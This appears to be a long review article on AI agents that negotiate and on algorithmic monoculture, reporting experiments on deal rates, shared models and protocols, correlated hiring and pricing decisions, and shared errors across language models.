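Aharon and colleagues also tested a game that contains a conflict, the Bargaining Table. Two players see a board of discs, and each assigns every disc to itself or the other player without seeing the other's assignments. When they agree on a disc, the player it is assigned to gets its value, and when they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. The researchers paired GPT-oss with the recorded choices of university students. The larger GPT-oss model earned 28.5 points on average, and its human partners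 earned 32.0. It did about as well as a simple program that gives each disc to the nearer player. The smaller model also earned 28.5, but its partners earned only 18.8. Instructing the larger model to be greedy reduced its earnings to 27.3.

Nearness evidently worked as a focal point for the larger model even though every disc was worth having. But the students' choices were fixed in advance, so they could not push back or hold out for more, and no two AI agents with opposed instructions faced each other. Ballestero and colleagues point out that an earlier study of buyers and sellers found no sign that AI agents made bargaining more uniform than it is among people. They name the conflict of interest between buyers and sellers as one difference from their own setting.

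## Do AI agents reach agreement more often when they share a model or a protocol?

Recent AI agents nearly always reach a deal when a buyer and a seller bargain over price, so sharing a model has little effect on whether they agree. It can, however, greatly affect who gets the better price. A shared protocol ought to prevent some failures, but the most direct test of this had only 30 negotiations per condition.

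### Nine models negotiate a supply contract

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over a supply contract. They used nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (Qwen). The seller can make a product for $30 a unit and the buyer can resell it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). The agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, with a message, until one accepts or ten rounds have passed. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

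Each extra round also reduces an agent's payoff, multiplying it by that agent's discount factor, which is between 0.4 and 0.9 and known to both agents. Game theory predicts that fully rational agents would settle in 1.25 rounds on average. If the buyer opens, they agree in the first round. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts immediately and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts, for an average of 1.5 rounds.

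In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average. When sellers opened, they tended to propose about 60 units, halfway between the two levels of demand, and the agents then had to negotiate a quantity that suited the buyer. The deals captured 95.4 per cent of the available value before deducting the cost of delay, and 66.2 per cent after. Liang and Xu treat the second figure as a stress test, because a round between AI agents takes only seconds.

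They then paired the strongest model from each company with the strongest from the others, in 1,440 negotiations. Every one ended in a deal. The table compares these mixed pairs with the same three models playing copies of themselves. (The mixed figures are averages over the six possible pairings of buyer and seller.)

| | Deal rate | Rounds | Value captured if delay is free | Value captured after the cost of delay |
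|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model on both sides | 100% | 3.2 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Different companies' models | 100% | 3.3 | 96.8% | 65.1% |

Sharing a model couldn't have raised the deal rate here, which was already at its maximum, and it didn't noticeably speed up agreement. The only sign of a benefit is in the third column. As a seller, Qwen3-Max captured 98.7 per cent of the value with a copy of itself but only 92 to 94 per cent with other companies' buyers, mostly because those pairs agreed on worse quantities.

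Agreement is easy in this game because there is always a contract that profits both sides, refusing earns nothing, and the agents know the formulas for each other's profits. Real negotiators often have alternatives to the deal and may not know whether any acceptable deal exists.

A high deal rate can also include deals that an agent should have refused. The three weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of their agreements, despite instructions not to. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 36.2 per cent. The strongest models never accepted such contracts when negotiating with themselves, and did so three times in the mixed negotiations, each time with Qwen as the seller.

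### Who gets the larger share

The split of the gains varied far more than the deal rate. When models played copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. The next table shows the buyer's share for every pairing of the three strongest models.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
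|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro buys** | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| **Qwen3-Max buys** | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Liang and Xu measured how much the choice of seller matters by swapping the roles of the same two models. The buyer got 54.3 per cent when GPT-5.2 sold to Gemini and 43.0 per cent when Gemini sold to GPT-5.2, a difference of 11 points. The difference was 7 points for GPT-5.2 and Qwen, and 18 points for Gemini and Qwen. A company that buys through one model and sells to customers who use another could therefore do well in one role and badly in the other.

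The models' reasoning gives some idea of why. Gemini tended to open by claiming 82 to 92 per cent of the gains. Qwen, when selling, tended to add a modest margin to its costs and let the buyer lead the bargaining. Liang and Xu only describe these habits, since their design can't show which part of a model's training produced them.

Two copies of a model don't necessarily split the gains evenly. The most uneven split in the table came when Qwen bargained with itself, and the seller got less than 9 per cent. Both copies have the same tendency, which favours buyers, so a firm selling through Qwen would have done better against either of the other companies' buyers than against another copy of Qwen.

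Older models showed a similar asymmetry between roles. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) paired nine models in every combination to haggle over electronics, vehicles and houses. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by 2.6 points, compared with 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer and the seller's model changed.

Owners can also influence how the gains are divided without changing the model. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the discount factors in the prompt affected the division more than any other factor varied, but all nine models still divided the gains more evenly than theory predicts. An impatient buyer facing a very patient seller should have received about 13 per cent but got 40 per cent on average, while a patient buyer should have received 91 per cent but got 71. The models seem to follow a loose convention,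 although the three rival companies that make them did not agree on one. This may partly explain why mixed pairs reach agreement so often.

### Evidence for and against sharing a model

Aghazada and colleagues (2026) found in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* that related models reach more deals. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, has nine simulated markets in which a buyer's agent haggles over goods such as cameras and drones. In some markets, the agents may lie, and in others, the seller has a monopoly or a bad reputation. The seller's opening price is always above the buyer's limit, so the agents can't reach a deal without bargaining.

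GPT-4o reached deals more often with other GPT models than with Gemini models in four of five markets. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash reached deals more often within their own family in all five. GPT-4o-mini did not follow this pattern. Lenience in the Gemini models alone wouldn't explain the results, because GPT-4o should then have reached deals more often with them too. Oh and colleagues suggest that shared architecture or training may give models compatible negotiating styles.

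Those models are now old, and they often failed to reach a deal. In the main tests, average deal rates for the GPT and Gemini buyers ranged from about 70 to 89 per cent. Later tests paired newer buyers with a seller running on DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open model. In negotiations over one product, a DeepSeek buyer reached a deal every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 99.8 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.1 99.6 per cent. If relatedness still helps at this level, it prevents one or two failures in several hundred negotiations. Two smaller open models from OpenAI reached deals with the same seller only about 89 per cent of the time. GPT-5.1 is just as unrelated to DeepSeek as they are, so they probably did worse because they are weaker models.

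Sharing a base model evidently doesn't make up for a bargaining rule that the other side won't accept. In one condition of the same tests, the buyer's offers followed a fixed schedule that rose steadily from half its budget to all of it, and DeepSeek sellers often left early. DeepSeek buyers on this schedule reached a deal with DeepSeek sellers only 12.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50.4 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 67.1 per cent for Claude.

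Unlike AgoraBench, *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) reports better results for mixed pairs. In its game, two agents share a supply of resources such as wood and stone. Each agent has private projects that need particular combinations, for example three wood and two stone for 50 points. The agents exchange up to five messages each and then place their orders at the same time. If the orders exceed the supply of any resource, both agents get nothing for that round. Each game lasts four rounds.

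The researchers varied how far the agents' goals conflicted. In the most competitive games, the two agents could together earn at most half of what they could have earned if each had the supply to itself. In the most compatible games, both could have everything they wanted. Three models played 720 games across all six pairings. Joint efficiency is the pair's combined reward as a percentage of the best possible. The table gives one average for the three same-model pairings and another for the three mixed ones. Each model counts equally in both averages, so the difference can't be due to one group having better models.

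| | Strong conflict | Some conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint efficiency, same model | 62.9% | 75.4% | 87.1% |
| Joint efficiency, different models | 72.5% | 80.4% | 90.1% |
| Rounds lost to excess orders, same model | 30.5% | 18.8% | 8.8% |
| Rounds lost to excess orders, different models | 19.0% | 11.9% | 5.0% |

The best competitive pairing was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 mini, at 79.8 per cent. Paired with copies of themselves, GPT-5 mini reached 68.2 per cent and Claude 63.7 per cent. The advantage of mixing models shrank from nearly 10 points to 3 as the conflict disappeared. Pairing a strong model with a weak one sometimes did worse than pairing the strong model with itself.

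Mixed pairs' advantage came from over-ordering less often, not from finding the ideal plan more often. In the most competitive games, they found it in 29 per cent of rounds, compared with 33 per cent for copies. Yao and colleagues think that differences in behaviour may help when goals conflict, though they didn't test why. One possibility is that two copies reason their way to the same scarce resource. Similarly, in the city-naming experiment, copies often gave the same answer even when they were trying to differ.

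Equal division, the most obvious shared convention, often wasted resources. In 12.5 per cent of rounds, both agents ordered the same amount of a shared resource, and nearly half of those rounds fell short of the best joint result. If one agent's projects need mostly wood and the other's mostly stone, giving each agent half of both leaves projects unfinished. When the researchers showed both agents in one pairing all the projects before they talked, wasteful equal splits fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent of rounds. The agents had apparently been splitting resources equally instead of finding out what the other side needed.

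### Why these results differ

Two agents can fail to agree in different ways, and being similar doesn't help with all of them. In AgoraBench, a negotiation fails when one side walks away or the talks stall, and a familiar style might well keep both sides talking. In the resource game, a round fails when the two orders overlap, and similar agents may be more likely to choose the same thing.

The order of moves probably matters too. In AgoraBench and the supply contract, an agent can accept a specific offer, so the agents don't have to predict each other's demands. The resource game ends with simultaneous orders, as in the Nash demand game. The agents can talk first, but they don't have to order what they said they would. A language model that judged the transcripts flagged broken agreements in 41.7 per cent of the rounds with excess orders. Some agents even forgot a split they had proposed.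 Broken agreements were almost as common for the pairing that could see all the projects.

The experiments also measure different things. A bad deal counts as a success in the deal rate but as a partial failure in joint efficiency. Two agents that always split everything equally would have a perfect deal rate but could still waste a quarter of the value.

Letting agents talk helped much more than either sharing a model or mixing models. Yao and colleagues ran a version of the resource game without messages, in which every agent played a copy of itself. In the most competitive games, nearly four rounds in five failed and joint efficiency was 18 per cent. Sharing a model was not enough for the agents to divide scarce resources reliably.

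### What a shared protocol adds

Many agents already communicate through a shared protocol. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to standardise how an agent connects to tools and data, such as a company's price list. In April 2025, Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), which standardises how agents find each other, hand over tasks and exchange messages. Under A2A, each agent publishes a card describing what it can do, and every task has a status such as "working", "input required" or "completed". More than 150 organisations had adopted A2A by 2026, according to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026).

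Albayaydh and Zhao point out that neither standard determines whether a negotiation will be efficient or fair. Two agents can exchange valid A2A messages and still demand incompatible shares. They therefore designed extra rules to run on top of A2A. Every offer must include a turn number, a proposed division and a deadline that neither side can change. An acceptance must identify the offer it accepts. A separate program can check each message and send it back if it breaks a rule.

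In the test, two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. The highest combined score is 400 points, when each agent gets all of the good it prefers. Splitting both goods equally gives 300. Other versions of the task used different values. The agents ran on two small models from Meta, with 30 negotiations for each model in each condition.

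| | Free-form talk | Structured messages | Structured and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, deal rate | 90% (about 97% after an audit) | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, efficiency of deals | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout, deal rate | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout, efficiency of deals | 76% | 84% | 83% |

The improvement in the deal rate is only one to three negotiations out of 30, which could easily be chance. An earlier run had put the smaller model's free-form deal rate at 70 per cent, but much of the shortfall came from software that failed to recognise acceptances. The researchers read the three remaining "failures" and found that two were real agreements. In one, the agent had clearly agreed to a division without using the word ACCEPT. A payment system reading the same conversation could make the same mistake. The most reliable benefit of a protocol may be that it prevents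 disputes over whether a deal exists.

With Llama 4 Scout, free-form deals captured about as much value as equal splits would have, and structured messages raised efficiency by 7 points. The structured prompts also differed from the free-form ones in other ways, so the message format may not account for the whole gain.

Liang and Xu repeated their main experiment, again with 2,160 negotiations, but allowed only numerical offers. The deal rate fell from 98.9 to 96.4 per cent, and the agents took slightly longer. Each company's models still tended to favour buyers or sellers as before, so that tendency doesn't depend on persuasion. A protocol that adds structure but leaves room for explanation is probably better than one that permits only prices.

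A common protocol also doesn't make different models behave alike. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidders can't gain by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them. As the winning bidder, Llama 4 Scout bid its true value in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 8B did so once. The bidder who valued the item most won every time, so a company that looked only at who won would have missed the difference.

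All of these experiments gave both agents the same rules, so none tested pairs of agents that followed different protocols, which is where a common standard should help most.

### A market with one developer's models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is closer to ordinary commerce. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. Each person had $100 to spend and told Claude beforehand what they wanted. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone or following a set negotiation protocol. They listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

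This shows that agents built on one developer's models can run a working market through conversation alone. We can't tell whether having a common developer helped, because no agent ran on another company's model. The number of deals is also hard to interpret without knowing how many worthwhile trades the agents missed. A proper comparison would rerun the market with an equally capable model from another developer representing half the people.

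Anthropic ran the market four times, varying the strength of the model. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. People didn't seem to notice the difference, and gave deals by the two models almost identical fairness ratings.

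A shared model could still make the outcomes of negotiations more uniform, even if it didn't lead to more agreements. Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* (2025) by having people write instructions for buyer and seller agents, then comparing the results with negotiations between people in the same setting. The agents' outcomes varied at least as much as the people's. When the researchers matched agents with different counterparties, the results depended on who had written the instructions, often more than on the information or code the agents shared.

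Instructions also mattered in a competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran and described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). According to Liang and Xu, 286 people entered prompts, and the resulting agents took part in 182,812 negotiations. Warmth in the prompt was an important factor in success, and dominance helped agents claim more value when they reached a deal. In *Project Deal*, by contrast, telling an agent to be aggressive had no significant effect on its prices once Anthropic accounted for what the owner had asked for. Employees who chatted with Claude for under ten minutes may have given less careful instructions than people trying to win a competition.

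### How much failure is left to prevent

For recent models in simple two-party negotiations, sharing a model prevents few failures, if any. Weaker agents may benefit more, as the older models in AgoraBench did. When agents must make competing claims at the same time, sharing a model may make failure more likely. There is much stronger evidence that the choice of model changes who gains, even when every negotiation ends in a deal.

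A shared rule for dividing gains could reduce delay, which a shared model hasn't done. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, only 1.1 per cent of the available value was lost to failed deals, so even a perfect convention could have recovered very little by preventing breakdowns. About 29 per cent was lost to delay, given the penalty the experiment set for waiting. Two agents that expected the same division could propose it in the first round and avoid most of that loss. Copies of the strongest models took about as many rounds as pairs from rival companies, so a common model didn't give them that kind of expectation, and their owners would have to supply the rule.

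## How can a shared model do harm when nothing goes wrong?

A shared model can do harm even when every negotiation ends in a deal. If many firms use one model to judge people or prices, they can end up worse off than if they had made separate, less accurate judgements, even when the model works as intended. A shared model can also lead every firm to reject the same person, or help firms charge more. Nearly all the evidence comes from hiring, lending and pricing, so applying it to bargaining takes some inference.

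### Two firms and a better ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each want to hire one person.

1. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can see.
2. Each firm chooses a ranking of the candidates. It can produce a private ranking, independent of the other firm's, or use a vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but every firm that uses it gets the same ranking with the same errors.
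3. The firms hire in a random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the best remaining candidate on its own list.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 200, 100 and 0. A private ranking puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. Errors follow the Mallows model, in which each extra pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

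| | Other firm uses a private ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Private ranking** | 124.1 | 122.8 |
| **Algorithm** | 127.9 | 123.7 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and get 123.7. They would have got 124.1 if both had kept their private rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow down every driver.

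The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms use the algorithm, the first hire is worth 147.4 on average and the second is worth 100. With private rankings, the figures are 142.9 and 105.4. The algorithm is better at picking the first person, but the second firm then has to take the runner-up from the same flawed list. With a private ranking, the second firm assesses the remaining candidates independently.

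Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that firms can fall into this trap at any level of private accuracy if two conditions hold:

- **Preference for the first position.** When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the candidate at the top of either list is worth more on average than the one in second place on that list. This is equivalent to saying that the firm hiring second would rather have its own ranking than an equally accurate copy of its rival's.
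- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm hiring second does better if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking, since that leaves better candidates behind.

Under these conditions, there is always some algorithm that is accurate enough for both firms to adopt but not accurate enough to make up for the lost independence. The range of accuracy where this happens can be narrow. In the example above, it happens only if the algorithm finds the best candidate between about 59.3 and 60.5 per cent of the time. Above that, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm.

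Whether the conditions hold also depends on how the errors are distributed. They always hold in the Mallows model, and they hold with three candidates if the errors in the candidates' scores follow a normal or Laplace distribution. With 15 candidates and Laplace errors, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case where a firm does better by copying its rival. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference. The losses they calculate are modest. In one example with normal errors, the two firms lose about 4 per cent, and in an example with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They point out that such a loss would be hard to notice because nothing would visibly break down.

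### Reading the same evidence

Ballestero and colleagues give a hiring example in which the shared source is no more accurate than the alternative. Half of all job seekers are highly productive. Two firms each have room for a quarter of the job seekers, and everyone applies to both. Half the applicants prefer one firm and half prefer the other. Each firm's AI agent can read either CVs or letters. With either source, an applicant's score is 1 if they are highly productive and 0 if not, plus random noise from a standard normal distribution.

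If both agents read the same source, they see the same scores. Together the firms have jobs for half the applicants, so they hire everyone who scores above 0.5. A highly productive applicant passes with probability Φ(0.5) = 0.69, where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and any other applicant passes with probability 0.31. As a result, 69 per cent of the people the firms hire are highly productive.

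If the agents read different sources, each applicant has two chances to pass, so the cutoff has to rise to about 1.05. A highly productive applicant then fails at any given firm with probability Φ(0.05) = 0.52, and at both with probability 0.52² = 0.27, so 73 per cent of these applicants get jobs. Among less productive applicants, 27 per cent get jobs. The firms' staff are therefore 73 per cent highly productive, four percentage points more than when the agents read the same source.

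The applicants' side of this example is more mixed, as the same arithmetic shows.

| | Same evidence | Different evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Productive applicant gets a job | 69% | 73% |
| Productive applicant gets the preferred job | 69% | 48% |
| Less productive applicant gets a job | 31% | 27% |
| Less productive applicant gets the preferred job | 31% | 15% |

When the firms read the same evidence, anyone who gets one offer gets both and can choose. Productive applicants are slightly more likely to end up with nothing but much more likely to get the job they want. Less productive applicants are less likely to end up with nothing and more likely to get the job they want.

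Peng and Garg (2023) prove a general version of this in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*. In their model, many firms agree on what makes a good applicant but see only noisy estimates, and applicants' preferences among firms vary at random. If each firm makes its own estimate, an applicant gets a job when the highest of those estimates is above the hiring cutoff. As the number of firms grows, the firms together hire almost only the best applicants, however noisy each estimate is, as long as very large errors are rare enough. If the firms share one estimate, they all make the same mistakes and adding firms does not correct them, though every applicant who gets a job gets their first choice.

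The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people go without one whether firms share an estimate of each applicant or make their own. A shared estimate also removes the advantage of sending out many applications, since a second firm will see the same score as the first. That helps people who can't afford to apply widely. Applying to a US college can cost up to $100, and Peng and Garg report that students who submitted 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

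In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) build on this and argue that the common worry about people being shut out is mistaken. If firms hire in turn from one ranking, the runner-up at one firm gets the job at the next. Under separate rankings, someone every firm ranks second can still end up jobless, because each firm hires someone else. They find the loss of information a better objection, but add that a single algorithm combining many different ones could match or beat separate algorithms, if it can be built.

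Their argument depends on a fixed number of places. They accept that a shared algorithm leaves more people with nothing if each firm instead takes everyone above a set score that doesn't change.

### Measuring refusal by everyone

Rishi Bommasani and other researchers introduced a measure of outcome homogenization in 2022, as Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) recount in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. It compares how many people every decision-maker rejects with how many chance would predict:

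homogenization = (share of people rejected by all *k* decision-makers) / (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ),

where *r*ⱼ is the share that decision-maker *j* rejects. A value of 1 means that the rejections overlap no more than independent ones would.

Say three lenders each refuse 20 per cent of the same 1,000 applicants. If they decided independently, 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent of applicants, or 8 people, would get no loan. If 40 people get no loan, homogenization is 40/8 = 5. If all three lenders use the same model in the same way, they refuse the same 200 people, so homogenization is 200/8 = 25. The ratio can be misleading on its own, because it gets larger as refusals get rarer. If the lenders shared a model that refused only 2 per cent, homogenization would be 2,500, but only 20 people would go without a loan.

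The 2022 work also tested whether sharing components makes outcomes more alike. On standard fairness benchmarks, sharing training data reliably increased homogenization, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results. Sharing a model also had mixed effects on agreement between bargaining agents.

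Cohen and colleagues explain one way that shared data can lead every lender to refuse the same people. Suppose a group of creditworthy people makes up 1 per cent of borrowers, and three lenders train their models on the same 100 records. The chance that the records include nobody from this group is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. All three lenders may then refuse the group's members, because their models have no data on the group, even though the models are very accurate overall. If each lender had collected its own 100 records, the chance that all three sets would omit the group would be about 5 per cent.

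### One vendor and 156 employers

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for the same effect in real decisions. Their data covered about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers and came from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants by how they played a set of online games. Its models advised against 41.8 per cent of applications on average, and employers usually rejected those applications without a person looking at them.

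Of the people who applied to four positions, pymetrics's models rejected 10 per cent from all four. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants, about 3 per cent would have been rejected from all four. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4 per cent from all ten. For every number of applications, the observed rate exceeded the researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate.

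Most of these people were assessed by different models at different employers. Employers shared 42 of the models, but few applicants applied to two employers that used the same one. But all the models used the same kind of evidence. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days. As in the CV example, firms' decisions can stop being independent when they rely on the same evidence, even if their models differ.

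Applicants were rarely rejected by every model. When the researchers ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant passed at least 52. But most people can't apply for everything. A person choosing at random among positions they might plausibly have tried needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 per cent. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

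For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejection by every company was about as common as chance would predict. They suggest that the excess may be peculiar to centralised screening. But the experiment probably understates how much independent employers' rejections overlap, because the experimenters had designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants vary more, and independent employers will often reject the same weak ones. For example, if three lenders each refuse half of their applicants with probability 0.3 and the other half with probability 0.1, the overall refusal rate is still 20 per cent. But about 14 people in 1,000 get no loan instead of 8, so homogenization is 1.75 even though the lenders share nothing.

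Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that every measure of excess agreement depends on the analyst's choice of baseline, and they show that estimates of monoculture can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different one.

### Are models too varied instead?

Some researchers worry about the opposite problem, *model multiplicity*, in which many equally accurate models give different answers about the same person, so the outcome depends on which model a firm happened to pick. Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested both concerns in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, using 50 language models, six prediction tasks and four versions of the prompt. The models were noticeably similar, but a person rarely got a bad result from all of them. Changing the prompt also led a single model to give somewhat different answers.

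Gorecki and Hardt's test suggests how people would fare if firms were spread across 50 models. If most firms in a market buy the same two or three, the people those models misjudge will have fewer other firms to try.

### When the customers pay

Sellers can gain from making similar decisions, unlike the firms in the hiring models, which lose by it. Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025), in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, study two firms that sell the same product and use algorithms to decide which customers should get a discount.

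In this example, two firms can each charge a full price of $20 or a discounted price of $10 and, for simplicity, have no costs. Three quarters of customers would pay $20 if they had to, and the rest would pay only $10. Each firm uses an algorithm that identifies a customer's type correctly 80 per cent of the time, and offers the discount to anyone it classifies as unwilling to pay full price. When the two firms' offers differ, customers who would pay $20 take the higher one 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because they didn't compare. Their model gives the following results.

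| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average price paid by customers willing to pay $20 | $17.04 | $18.00 |
| Other customers who get no offer they will accept | 4% | 20% |
| Each firm's profit per customer | $7.59 | $7.75 |

The algorithms are equally accurate in both columns. With independent errors, a customer whom one firm misjudges can often get the discount from the other, but not when both firms make the same errors. The firms gain from this because neither has to worry about the other undercutting it when it offers a customer the full price.

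Jo, Creel and colleagues prove that customers always lose as the errors become more correlated, provided both firms still find it worthwhile to follow their algorithms. Whether the firms gain depends on how carefully customers compare prices. Let *R* be the full price divided by the discounted one (taking costs as zero) and *θ* the share of customers willing to pay full price. Firms prefer correlated errors when the probability that a customer takes the higher of two prices is below

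(*Rθ* − 1) / (2*θ*(*R* − 1)).

In the example, this threshold is one third. Correlation is therefore most attractive to firms when customers shop around, which is when competition would otherwise lower prices the most. A firm will sometimes even choose a less accurate model because it is closer to its rival's. US law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, but two firms that each choose the same model because it suits their business are unlikely to be breaking it.

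### What may carry over to bargaining

None of these models or datasets involves haggling, so what follows is inference.

Agents that share a model may all refuse the same party. Suppose four buyers' agents each turn away 10 per cent of suppliers. If their judgements are independent, all four reject one supplier in 10,000. If they share a model and judge every supplier the same way, all four reject one in ten. Hedden and Raghavan's reply works for a buyer that needs exactly one supplier and will sign with somebody, but it works less well for lenders, insurers or firms that will deal with anyone whose terms clear a fixed threshold. In those markets a shared misjudgement can cause bargaining failure, even though each refusal looks like an ordinary business decision.

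Unlike the applicants in these models, a supplier can lower its price, so the harm may be bad terms everywhere instead of no deal. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, for example, sellers using Qwen3-Max did worst against buyers using the same model. If every buyer used that model, such a seller could close every deal and never find a better offer.

Easy agreement between two parties can also harm people outside the negotiation. Suppose a manufacturer's agent and a retailer's agent settle quickly on a wholesale price because both rely on the same estimate of what shoppers will pay. If rival manufacturers and retailers also use that estimate, and it is too high for some shoppers, those shoppers may face high prices in every shop. As in the pricing model, the firms have no reason to complain and may have a reason to keep the shared estimate.

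An investigator could look for the first kind of harm by using the homogenization measure with "no deal" or "terms below a given level" in place of rejection. That requires following the same supplier or borrower across many firms, as Bommasani and colleagues did with job applicants, so a single firm's records of its own negotiations aren't enough.

Bargaining may also produce less uniform outcomes than screening. A hiring vendor's model gives the same score whenever it sees the same game results, but negotiating agents follow different owners' instructions and respond to what the other side says. The experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra found no extra uniformity among such agents, but it measured only how much outcomes varied overall, so the same people could still be getting the worst outcomes repeatedly.

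## How often do different AI models make the same mistake?

A firm that doesn't want to use the same model as a rival can buy one from another vendor. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Models from different vendors often do so on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Switching from the rival's model to any other removes a good part of the overlap, but choosing one from a different vendor removes only a little more.

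### Agreement and shared error

Two models that each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly will agree at least 81 per cent of the time even if their errors are independent, because both will be right that often. Agreement rises with accuracy, so a high agreement rate isn't evidence of a shared flaw. One way to correct for this is to keep only the questions that both models got wrong and count how often they gave the same wrong answer.

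Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions with four options each. Model A gets 200 wrong and model B gets 150 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 30 questions, and if they then picked among the three wrong options at random, they would give the same wrong answer on 10. Now suppose both are wrong on 80 questions and give the same wrong answer on 48. When both err, they agree 48/80 = 60 per cent of the time, against a baseline of one third. This rate does not capture a separate sign of dependence, which is that both were wrong on 80 questions instead of 30. Together, the two effects produce 48 identical mistakes instead of 10.

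The baseline of one third assumes that all the wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If one of them attracts 70 per cent of wrong answers and the others 15 per cent each, two models that err independently will still choose the same wrong option in 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5 per cent of the cases where both are wrong. Much of the apparent overlap would then come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models. The overlap would still be a problem for a firm that wanted a second opinion, because the second model would often repeat the first one's mistake.

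Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, deal with both problems. They divide the identical mistakes by the number of questions on which at least one model erred, which gives 48/270 = 17.8 per cent in the example. They estimate the chance level from how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same questions. If that figure were 53.5 per cent, chance would produce about 5 per cent. The corrected score is

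(observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.178 − 0.050) / (1 − 0.050) ≈ 0.13,

where 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce.

### Hundreds of models on two leaderboards

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the simpler measure on two public leaderboards, one from the model-hosting company Hugging Face and the other Stanford University's Helm.

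| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected from random choice among wrong options | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs of models above that level | 100% | 97.5% |

They also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, across 1,800 pairings, and compared a quarter of the ratings with their own. An error here is the gap between a model's rating and the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65.

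A regression then separated the effects of developer, architecture and accuracy. Sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm, but had no clear effect on the CV ratings. Sharing a base architecture, which the researchers could check only on Hugging Face, added 7.6 points. On Helm, the rate rose by 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, about six times the effect of a shared developer.

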